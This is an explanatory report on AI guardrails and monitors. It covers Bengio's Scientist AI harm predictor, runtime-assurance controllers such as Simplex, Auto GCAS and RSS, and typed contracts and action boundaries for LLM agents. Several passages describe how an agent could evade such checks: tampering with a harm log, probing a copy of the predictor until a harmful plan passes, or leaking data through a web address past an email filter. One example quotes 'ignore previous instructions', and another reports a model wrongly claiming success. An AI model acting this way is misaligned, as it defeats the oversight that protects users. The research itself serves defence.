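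No easy test for ordinary harmful plans is known, but nobody has proved that one is impossible. The results about containment and filters cover all programs or specially constructed models, rather than ordinary plans in particular. Debate might provide an easy test for some plans, if the dispute can be reduced to a question that a person can answer reliably.

Until then, designers can replace the property they care about with a narrower one they can check. A laboratory that makes DNA to order could let an AI request only sequences from an approved list, which a program can compare letter by letter. The list would keep out a new virus, provided nobody can assemble one from approved pieces, but also a new medicine until people had examined its sequence themselves and added it.

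## The safety case for a predictor without goals as a checker

An approved list can only cover actions that somebody has already examined. Yoshua Bengio wants a checker that can also judge new actions by predicting whether they would lead to harm. His design, *Scientist AI*, is a predictor without goals that LawZero is developing. It would work alongside an AI agent and block any action whose predicted risk is too high.

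Bengio and his co-authors have gradually built a mathematical case for the design. A 2024 paper shows how to estimate harm cautiously when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. A July 2026 paper argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that gives false estimates in pursuit of a hidden aim.

### A cautious choice among plausible theories

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio supports laws requiring developers to test AI systems for bad behaviour, but thinks testing is not enough. A system can pass every test and still do harm in a situation nobody tested. He would like a checker to estimate the risk of each action when the agent proposes it.

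*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. A majority vote could overrule that member's correct prediction of harm, but the committee cannot underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

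A large enough set of theories would include one that predicts disaster from every action, so the checker has to leave out implausible theories. It gives each theory a prior probability. As data arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to those data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities. The checker ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept.

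Suppose that three theories remain after some data:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average estimate, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.9%. If α is 5%, the checker keeps A and B but drops C, and its estimate is 2%. If α is 0.5%, it also keeps C, and its estimate rises to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the checker's estimate is never below the risk according to the true theory, provided that

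α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof works because real data rarely make the truth look very improbable. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above α, so the checker always keeps the true theory.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the checker considers, and that theory's prior may be tiny. If the prior is one in a million and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 1 in 20 million. The checker could then block an action because of a theory with a posterior of one in ten million. The designer also cannot work out the right α without knowing which theory is true.

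A simpler rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm, which is theory C in the example. If the data are independent samples from an unchanging source, this theory's estimate eventually stays at or above the true risk. But the result gives no general figure for how much data that takes, and an agent's actions usually change what it observes next.

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a small game. An agent chooses among ten levers, whose rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, with 1,024 possibilities. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game explodes and ends. This imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 turns each.

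With α close to 0, the checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the checker did about as well as one that used the weighted average. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A 95% guarantee in this game would need α below about 1 in 20,000, which probably means rejecting nearly everything. Even a checker that was given the hidden list allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, because 25 actions at 10% risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

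Another difficulty is that the checker learns about harm from records. The theories "the log shows harm when harm occurs" and "harm is whatever the log shows" make the same predictions while the log works. If an agent disables the log, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a cautious checker would keep both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the checker could block the first attempt to tamper with the log.

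All of this assumes that the checker can calculate the posteriors, which is infeasible for theories about the whole world, so a neural network would have to approximate them. One of the six open problems at the end of the paper is how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the network's estimates.

### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* discusses how to train such a network. Ordinary language models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text they learn to continue, and training on people's ratings can then lead them to flatter or deceive. A checker with either fault might approve a harmful action because it favours the outcome or because approval pleases its users.

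The proposed training data therefore keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X". Software would first convert every source into statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so it would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" The software would record direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as claims, along with who made them, where and when. For example, the dataset would include the statement that the Flat Earth Society's website says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but not that the Earth is doing so. The paper sets requirements for this conversion but gives no finished algorithm.

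The predictor then has to work out which claims are true. Suppose X has a prior probability of 20%, and a certain newspaper would report X 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The report raises the probability of X to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A report of X from a second, independent newspaper with the same track record would raise the probability that X is true to 69%, but a report copied from the first newspaper would leave it at 43%. A model that only imitates text would learn to repeat X more often in both cases.

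To make the predictor estimate whether X itself is true, a companion model called the *Explainer* generates statements that could account for each record. If someone has claimed X, these must include "X is true". The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and training adjusts these estimates to fit the data. The researchers expect training to favor facts as explanations, because one fact about a chemical can account for the claims about it in hundreds of papers. They acknowledge that this needs testing, particularly in subjects where nearly all the data are claims.

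Training pushes the network towards the Bayesian posterior, and the network gets a perfect score only when every answer matches that posterior. The paper calls such a predictor honest, meaning that it reports what the evidence supports regardless of the answer's effect. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. A real network would also fall short of the posterior, and the proofs of accuracy apply only as computing power and data grow without limit.

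### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training is unaffected by what happens when people use the predictor's answers. Suppose a company publishes forecasts of bank failures and rewards its network whenever a forecast comes true. If a forecast of failure frightens customers into withdrawing their money and the bank fails, the network gets its reward. Training would then favour forecasts that cause bank failures. A network trained only on historical bank records cannot improve its score this way, because its forecasts have no effect on those records.

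The rule also covers less obvious kinds of feedback, such as saving several versions of the network and keeping whichever is most accurate after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as a checker must, but it cannot get a better score by causing one effect instead of another.

The formal definition uses pairs of futures that the prior treats alike. For example, a counter might move one step left or right each turn, with odds that a published forecast can shift. If the prior treats left and right symmetrically, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the counter towards +5 must pull it equally towards −5, so it cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the counter to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the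 researchers have not analysed. They require only the training process to be invariant, because a partly trained network almost certainly will not be.

The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so each answer depends only on the current question and its context. This makes it harder for a hidden process to carry out a long plan. However, a checker would often need a history of earlier queries to notice an agent spreading a harmful plan over many small steps. The surrounding software may include that history in the context, but this restores some of the memory that the design leaves out.

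People can add later observations of what an answer led to to a larger dataset, but only for a new training run. This is a versioned update with the added condition that the outcomes of using one predictor must not determine which predictor people select next. This condition may be hard to meet in a market. A company that dropped every version its customers disliked would be selecting for approval, even if each training run followed the rules.

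### When the predictor blocks an action

According to the Irish Examiner's *Computer scientist to develop 'honest' AI that will spot rogue systems*, the plan at LawZero's launch was to block any action whose probability of harm exceeded a threshold. A simple threshold works badly when danger is already present. If a patient has a 1% chance of dying whatever action is taken, a threshold of 0.5% would block every action, including harmless ones.

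The 2026 rule compares the risk with what would happen if the system abstained. Let p₁ be the probability of harm if the action goes ahead and p₀ the probability if it does not. The excess risk, in natural log-odds, is

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

and the system blocks the action if this is at least α, which here is a threshold for risk. If the probability of harm is 0.1% when the system abstains and 1% when it acts, the excess is −4.6 − (−6.9), or about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system blocks the action.

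Because log-odds measure relative changes, the rule is stricter for rare harms than for common ones. An action that raises the risk from 10% to 20% has an excess of only 0.8 and stays below the same threshold, although it adds about ten times as much absolute risk. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would probably want a lower threshold where the background risk is high.

Small increases can also add up. If 50 actions each raise the log-odds by 0.1, and these increases accumulate, a risk of 0.1% grows to about 13% without the system blocking anything. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole period of use. It suggests dividing a risk budget among the actions, but leaves the details to future work. It also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is not true in a moving car.

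Designers still have to define harm. They would describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor would allow for several interpretations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem, but argues that its safety case doesn't need a perfect definition. The theorem does hold for whatever event the designers choose, but an agent could still do damage that the definition leaves out.

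### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the blocking rule would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the overall limit. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define these quantities, the researchers sort all possible predictors into bands by training score, so predictors in the same band are about equally far from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band.

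Suppose R_shell is one in a trillion. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the chance of getting one is at most one in a billion. If the factor is 10 billion, the bound rises to 1%. If it is a trillion, the bound is 100%, so the theorem rules nothing out.

A factor of a trillion is conceivable, since almost no random network can translate French but a large share of trained ones can. C_bad excludes such general improvement because it compares only predictors with similar scores. It would still be large if training tended to produce networks with goals rather than equally accurate ones without them, for instance because goal-directed search was an easy way to make good predictions. The researchers consider this unlikely because training doesn't reward causing harm, so any such tendency would have to come from an accidental correlation.

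The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the original fraction, which is at most R_shell, and averaging over the bands gives the result. The result therefore depends entirely on C_bad and R_shell, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

It argues that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many errors. In one example, the predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. For the chatbot to cause this harm, the predictor would have to miss the danger in perhaps 100 conversational turns per user, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

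But errors in a single network are unlikely to be independent. A network that consistently underrates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors because of one fault, and such a fault might be common. The researchers say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In an appendix, they note that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors have little effect on the training score. They require training to include plenty of questions about harm, which should make such errors affect the score more, but only experiments could show how well this works.

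The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior, so it is safe as long as the posterior would be safe behind the blocking rule. This result doesn't depend on what training favours, but it doesn't show that a network somebody could actually train would be safe.

### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and self-fulfilling forecasts

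Training a network for accuracy could still produce an internal process with goals that nobody rewarded. Such a process might answer honestly while little is at stake, then understate the risk of an action that furthers its goals. The paper responds that the process would have to produce a pattern of false estimates, which would lower its training score, and that predictors with such a pattern should be rare among those with similar scores. The process would also gain nothing in training by manipulating future data, because the dataset is fixed.

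This reply is useful because it turns the worry about hidden goals into a claim about R_shell and C_bad, and researchers can look for evidence about both. It does not show that hidden goals cannot arise, however, and a process that understated only a few extremely serious risks might lose very little of its score.

The posterior could also contain a theory that involves a secret malicious agent, if that theory best explains some of the data. Modelling such an agent does not make the predictor malicious. The researchers argue that an honest predictor would forecast the harm the agent intends, so the system would block more actions.

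A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, since a network may contain accurate information about a danger but output what a person would say instead. Scientist AI partly addresses this by letting users ask about X itself rather than what somebody would claim about X. The Explainer must also produce the considerations behind an answer, and the predictor assigns each one a probability that contributes to the result. A convincing explanation that does not support its conclusion should therefore lower the network's score.

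This only works for knowledge the network can put into words. The paper acknowledges that some internal information may never appear in an explanation, and says that its safety bound doesn't require solving this problem fully. The bound therefore has to cover whatever the explanations leave out.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem even for an honest predictor. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 50% or less, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers panic. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate. The predictor estimates what would follow from each forecast, and separate software chooses which to publish using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm, which here is 10%.

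Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. If the police guard a house whenever the forecast risk of burglary exceeds 50%, the risk might be 10% with a guard and 90% without one. The software would then publish the forecast with the smallest error, or publish nothing. In both examples, a choice that affects the world still has to be made, but the design moves it out of the network and into code that people can read. This is an improvement, although it makes the people who write the code responsible for a difficult judgement.

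### What an agent could still exploit

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as an ideal guardrail that would block other systems' harmful actions. The safety case is about whether the predictor would betray its users. The announcement notes that it does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Several of these exclusions matter a great deal for a predictor that supervises another AI.

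The most serious gap in the safety case is honest mistakes. The paper considers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than actual outcomes. If the data contain no sign that a certain chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor will approve it. A single mistake could be enough to cause serious harm if the approved action releases a dangerous virus or gives an agent control of a computer network.

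The argument also does not cover adversarial queries, but a capable agent chooses the actions the predictor sees. If the agent has a copy of the predictor, it can try variants of a harmful plan in private until one passes, so even a very low error rate may give little protection. The paper's accuracy results apply to the questions the predictor normally receives, and the paper acknowledges that the predictor may still answer some rare questions overconfidently. An agent under pressure to get its actions approved would tend to find those questions.

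The data format may offer some protection. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the software records that somebody wrote them, so the predictor receives them as a fact about the document rather than as a command. This helps against attempts to command the predictor, but not against a plan whose danger it fails to predict. Attackers could also target the software that separates facts from claims, or the predictor's training data.

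Bengio hopes to use the predictor to build agents as well as to check other people's. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him, he would surround it with software that sends it a different question at each stage, so that together they form a capable agent. Businesses want agents, and he thinks these might be as honest as the predictor inside them. But the whole system would choose actions in pursuit of goals, and the July argument does not cover the safety of such systems.

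### As smart as the agent it monitors

When Bengio launched LawZero, he said that the predictor serving as a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* and Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). This view is consistent with the proof that some language models defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do.

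The requirement limits what the safety case can show about bounded designs. Scientist AI restricts a checker's goals, memory and actions, but not its intelligence. If the safety case succeeds, it will show that a very intelligent system can be safe in itself, but not that a less intelligent system can constrain a more intelligent one. The requirement may be stricter than necessary for work that is easy to check, such as a formal proof, but Bengio wants Scientist AI to judge plans that have no easy check.

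Even a predictor as intelligent as the agent may not be enough, because the agent needs to find only one harmful action that passes, while the predictor has to recognise all of them. It helps that the predictor can see the proposed action and can refuse when it is uncertain. But if it refuses often, people will be tempted to raise the risk threshold for refusal.

Training a predictor as capable as the agent would also be expensive. TRT World reports that Bengio wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the same scale as the leading models. Someone who stole a predictor that powerful could use its forecasts to choose the most damaging plan, because a short program can turn a predictor into an agent.

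### LawZero's progress and the missing tests

LawZero began in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World reports that it has more than a dozen researchers and $30 million in initial funding, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the funding at $40 million. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier, but that his work at LawZero had made him much more confident. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he now believed it possible to build AI systems without hidden goals. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories still preferred autonomous agents, which are expected to bring quicker profits and lower costs. He also wanted strong governance, since people could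 misuse even a safe method.

The July 2026 safety case advanced the theory considerably, but it contains no experiments with a trained predictor. It also complicates the original plan to start from open-source models, because the full design avoids ordinary language models, which have already learned to imitate people. LawZero could still retrain such a model on the new kind of data and see whether it becomes more honest. This would be much cheaper than training a predictor from scratch, but a good result would be only indirect evidence about such a predictor.

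One study on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, a model might learn to recognise when it is in training and behave differently afterwards. This risk is a reason to want a predictor with no motive to behave that way, but the study did not test whether Scientist AI would be one.

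*AI Safety* (2026), which is not a LawZero paper, treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor could forecast the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would add further protection. This is a sensible way to use a predictor whose estimates may be wrong, but the paper offers no evidence of how accurate they would be.

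*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests several tests. Researchers could ask a trained predictor about "X" and "someone claimed X" in many subjects, and check that it still distinguishes the two statements when the question is reworded or translated. They could also train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by score, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare. If the search found none, that would be weaker evidence, since it might have missed some, and no feasible number of training runs could confirm a rate of one in a trillion.

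## Fixed safety controllers in aircraft, vehicles and software agents

For decades, engineers have let simple, fixed programs override more capable controllers, though nobody has yet tested a trained Scientist AI as a checker. These programs can be less capable than the systems they check because they only have to work out whether a simple escape from danger would still succeed, and carry it out before it is too late.

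### Using simplicity to control complexity

The best-known design began as a way to upgrade software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The factory never adopted it, partly because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

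Running the software on three computers and following the majority does not help engineers upgrade it safely. If they upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

The *Simplex architecture* uses two different controllers. A complex one normally runs the machine, and a simple one that engineers have verified takes over when the complex one is about to cause harm. Their commands can differ as long as both meet the safety requirements.

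Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a much faster one. They can put the fast program in a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. Another program then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

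Many commands have no such test. Engineers may be unable to tell whether turning a rudder by two degrees is the best thing to do, but they can work out whether the aircraft would still be stable afterwards. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the complex controller's other commands.

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example. Boeing designed its normal controller specifically for that aircraft, to optimise flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can handle. Sha calls the secondary controller simple because engineers understand it well, not because it is short.

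The complex component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients press a button to give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

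### The last moment for an escape

Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called *runtime assurance*, which monitor a controller while it operates and replace or modify its unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car out of any state that makes a crash inevitable. The states from which the backup controller can still avoid harm are called the *recoverable set*.

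If the car has speed v and can brake at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Its state is therefore recoverable if

v² / (2b) ≤ distance to the wall

At 20 metres per second (m/s), with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 40 metres from the wall and the monitor predicts the car's position half a second ahead. If the car keeps its speed, it will then be 30 metres away and still able to stop, so the monitor allows the command. Half a second later, the same command would bring the car to 20 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the command and brakes, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

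*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as an equation. In words, it is

command sent = the main controller's command, if the predicted next state is recoverable
command sent = the backup controller's command, otherwise

If the car starts in a recoverable state, each command either leads to another recoverable state or is overridden by the backup, which by definition can keep the car safe from any recoverable state. This holds however the main controller chooses its commands, whether it is a student driver, a neural network or a program designed to crash the car.

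Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. This matters in commercial aviation, where failures that break safety constraints must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could never establish such a low rate for a complicated learning system.

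The backup also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A car can stop, but most aeroplanes have to keep moving, so their backup might fly in a circle at a safe height. A spacecraft might enter an orbit that stays clear of other objects. The monitor then only has to check that the backup can reach that state, because the machine can remain there safely.

Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance, but this becomes infeasible for machines with many variables, and the methods often exclude safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state during operation. This is usually much easier, but small simulation errors matter more in longer manoeuvres.

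Switching to a backup can also be abrupt. A car whose only safety measure was to brake as hard as possible would be uncomfortable to ride in. Some filters instead apply the safe command closest to the main controller's, which gives a smoother ride but usually needs more computing.

As in the water tank example, the guarantee depends on an accurate model. If ice doubles a car's stopping distance, or damage changes how an aircraft responds to its controls, the monitor may classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable. Engineers can design the monitor for a range of conditions, but it then has to intervene earlier.

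### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

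Auto GCAS compares a map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would take if it began its escape manoeuvre. It intervenes when that path would come within a safety margin of the ground. A steep dive from a great height does not trigger it, because pulling up would still work. The F-16 always performs the same manoeuvre, rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

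The designers wanted the system to intervene only after an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground.

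The system's three main requirements were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. For instance, a faulty navigation unit must not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low-level flying, or turn the system off.

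The designers paid so much attention to false alarms because pilots might respond to them by disabling the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. For lift doors, avoiding missed detections matters more than avoiding false alarms, because an unnecessary reopening delays passengers by a few seconds, but a person the sensor misses could be injured.

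The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an older AFRL count. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents, and probably includes a later rescue. Three quarters of F-16 deaths occur in crashes where a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

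Auto GCAS's saves are strong evidence that a fixed program can usefully override a far more capable controller. A pilot can plan a mission and fight another aircraft, while Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre and a map. But the pilots it saved wanted to avoid the ground and had lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to notice the danger. It has not had to stop a pilot who was trying to crash, and such a pilot could turn it off.

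### A safe distance between two cars

A car has to avoid other vehicles that may brake at any moment. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of formal rules for doing this, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The rule for following another car assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a lower rate that it can be sure of achieving.

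If the rear car has speed v_r, the front car has speed v_f, and the response time is ρ, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_rear) − v_f² / (2b_front)

where a is the rear car's acceleration during the response time, and b_rear and b_front are the two braking rates. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and the cars brake at 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² respectively. In half a second, the rear car covers 15 + 0.4 = 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 31.5²/8 = 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16 = 56.3 metres, so the gap has to be about

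15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 = 83 metres

A fixed program can make this calculation many times a second, whatever method the car uses to plan its route. If the gap becomes too small, the program applies the brakes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would shrink from 83 metres to about 21. The larger gap makes sense for wet roads or worn tyres, but on a busy motorway other drivers will pull into it, and the car will have to drop back each time. Somebody has to decide how much caution is reasonable, because the formula does not determine it.

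RSS is designed to keep a car from causing a crash, provided that its sensors measure distances and speeds correctly. The car can still be in a collision that another driver causes, such as being hit from behind.

A car can avoid crashing and still fail to complete its journey. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work focused on problems such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper also covers whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible. For example, a delivery van could pass every collision check on a detour that leaves it without enough battery to reach its last customer.

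### Computing a shield

The shield at the water tank applies the same principle to a program that learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish shielding from the other main way of making such learning safer, which is to change the program's reward so that risky behaviour scores less. A program trained that way may still take a risk if the reward is large enough, whereas a shield blocks the risky action.

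A computer can turn a formal safety rule and a model of the system into a shield by finding the recoverable states by elimination. Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can keep its speed the same or change it by one in either direction, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. The rule is that the robot must never hit the wall.

The computer begins with every state in which the robot has not hit the wall, then deletes those in which every choice causes an immediate crash. At speed 3 with one free cell left, the robot can only slow to speed 2, so it will crash. It will also crash at speed 2 with no free cells left. On the next pass, the computer deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because slowing to speed 2 would use up both cells and leave the robot in a state that was already deleted.

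The state with speed 3 and three free cells remains, because the robot can move two cells, then one, then stop. When a pass deletes no more states, those left are the recoverable set, and the shield keeps the robot inside it.

Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot may slide one cell further than intended. The computer then deletes any state in which every choice the robot has could lead to a crash or a deleted state. Because this covers the worst case, the robot has to slow down earlier, even on days when the floor is dry. With a rough model, it has to be even more cautious.

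Shielding can also speed up learning, as it did with the water tank. But an agent may not learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous.

The number of possible states is a more serious obstacle. The tank's game had only 602 positions, but a system with ten variables, each with 100 possible values, has 100¹⁰ states, or a hundred billion billion. For such systems, engineers need a simpler model or a monitor that, like Auto GCAS, looks ahead from the current state.

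### Typed contracts for software agents

Designers can also restrict what an office assistant built on a language model does. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes actions in a company's customer-management software. The application carries out only actions that have a *typed contract*. The contract for creating a client, for example, specifies which fields the model must fill in, what kind of information each can hold, which users may create clients, and which part of the application performs the action.

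The model can choose only from actions that the current user is allowed to perform. Before an action takes effect, fixed code checks permission again and validates the information. If a request could refer to several clients, the software asks the user which one they mean. It also holds some requests, such as a plan to create a client and then an invoice, until a person approves them.

Sohail and Haider tested the system on 25 tasks, many of which they had designed to provoke mistakes. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and ran the tasks once with all the controls on and once with permission filtering, validation and human confirmation switched off.

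| | Controls on | Controls off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed human intervention | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for an ordinary action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

The controls helped the model complete more tasks, partly because their error messages were more useful. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, validation reported the missing fields and the model asked the user for them. Without validation, the model received only a general failure message and guessed values until its third attempt succeeded.

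Both unsafe actions affected the wrong client. In one case, a user asked to update "John's" phone number when the records contained three people called John. The model picked the wrong one and reported success. The application's ordinary security checks could not catch this, because the user had permission to edit every John and the new data was valid. With the controls on, the software listed the three Johns and asked the user to choose.

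This is encouraging, but the study is small. Sohail and Haider built the system they tested, used one application, and ran each task once under each condition. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of office work, zero unsafe actions in 25 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. Also, only one of the two versions had human help. The version without controls was the same software with parts turned off, rather than a system designed to work without them, which may explain why every unconfirmed multi-step task failed.

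Sohail and Haider reply that more trials would not change the results for rules that code enforces. If the code correctly leaves "delete client" off the list of actions, no model can select it. This is a good argument for permission checks, but it does not cover all the controls. The system asked for clarification in only three of the four tasks with ambiguous names. If a model supplied the ID number of the wrong John, the search would find one client and the system would detect no ambiguity.

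Writing good contracts also takes work. One contract for updating clients left out some default values, and the system wrongly rejected five requests in a row until somebody corrected the contract. A contract that was too permissive would have let harmful actions through without any visible sign.

### A fixed boundary around everything an agent does

A contract offers no protection if an agent can act without using it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can query a database, send email and browse the web. A filter searches its emails for sensitive information. The agent puts private data from the database into a web address and opens that address in the browser, so the data leaves the company without passing through the filter.

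McCann, of the software company Mashin, proposes separating computation from action. The agent's program can calculate anything, but it can't directly send a message, change a file or open a web page. It has to submit a structured request to a single boundary, which checks the requester's permissions and either performs the action or refuses. The boundary applies fixed rules and does not need to learn. It examines the request rather than the program that produced it, so the limits on predicting program behavior don't apply.

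Operating systems already use a similar arrangement when a program tries to open a file. McCann adds formal proofs, reported in a companion paper, that every action in his design passes through the boundary. These proofs establish that the agent cannot bypass the rules, but McCann acknowledges that they do not ensure that the rules are correct, so the boundary would also enforce a bad policy.

In the web-address example, McCann's design would route the request to open the page through the boundary, but the boundary could still approve it if the agent had permission to browse. The boundary would also need a rule that detects the hidden data or limits browsing to approved sites. The design specifies where such a rule would go, but its builders would still have to come up with the rule themselves.

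### Whether the same conditions hold for a general agent

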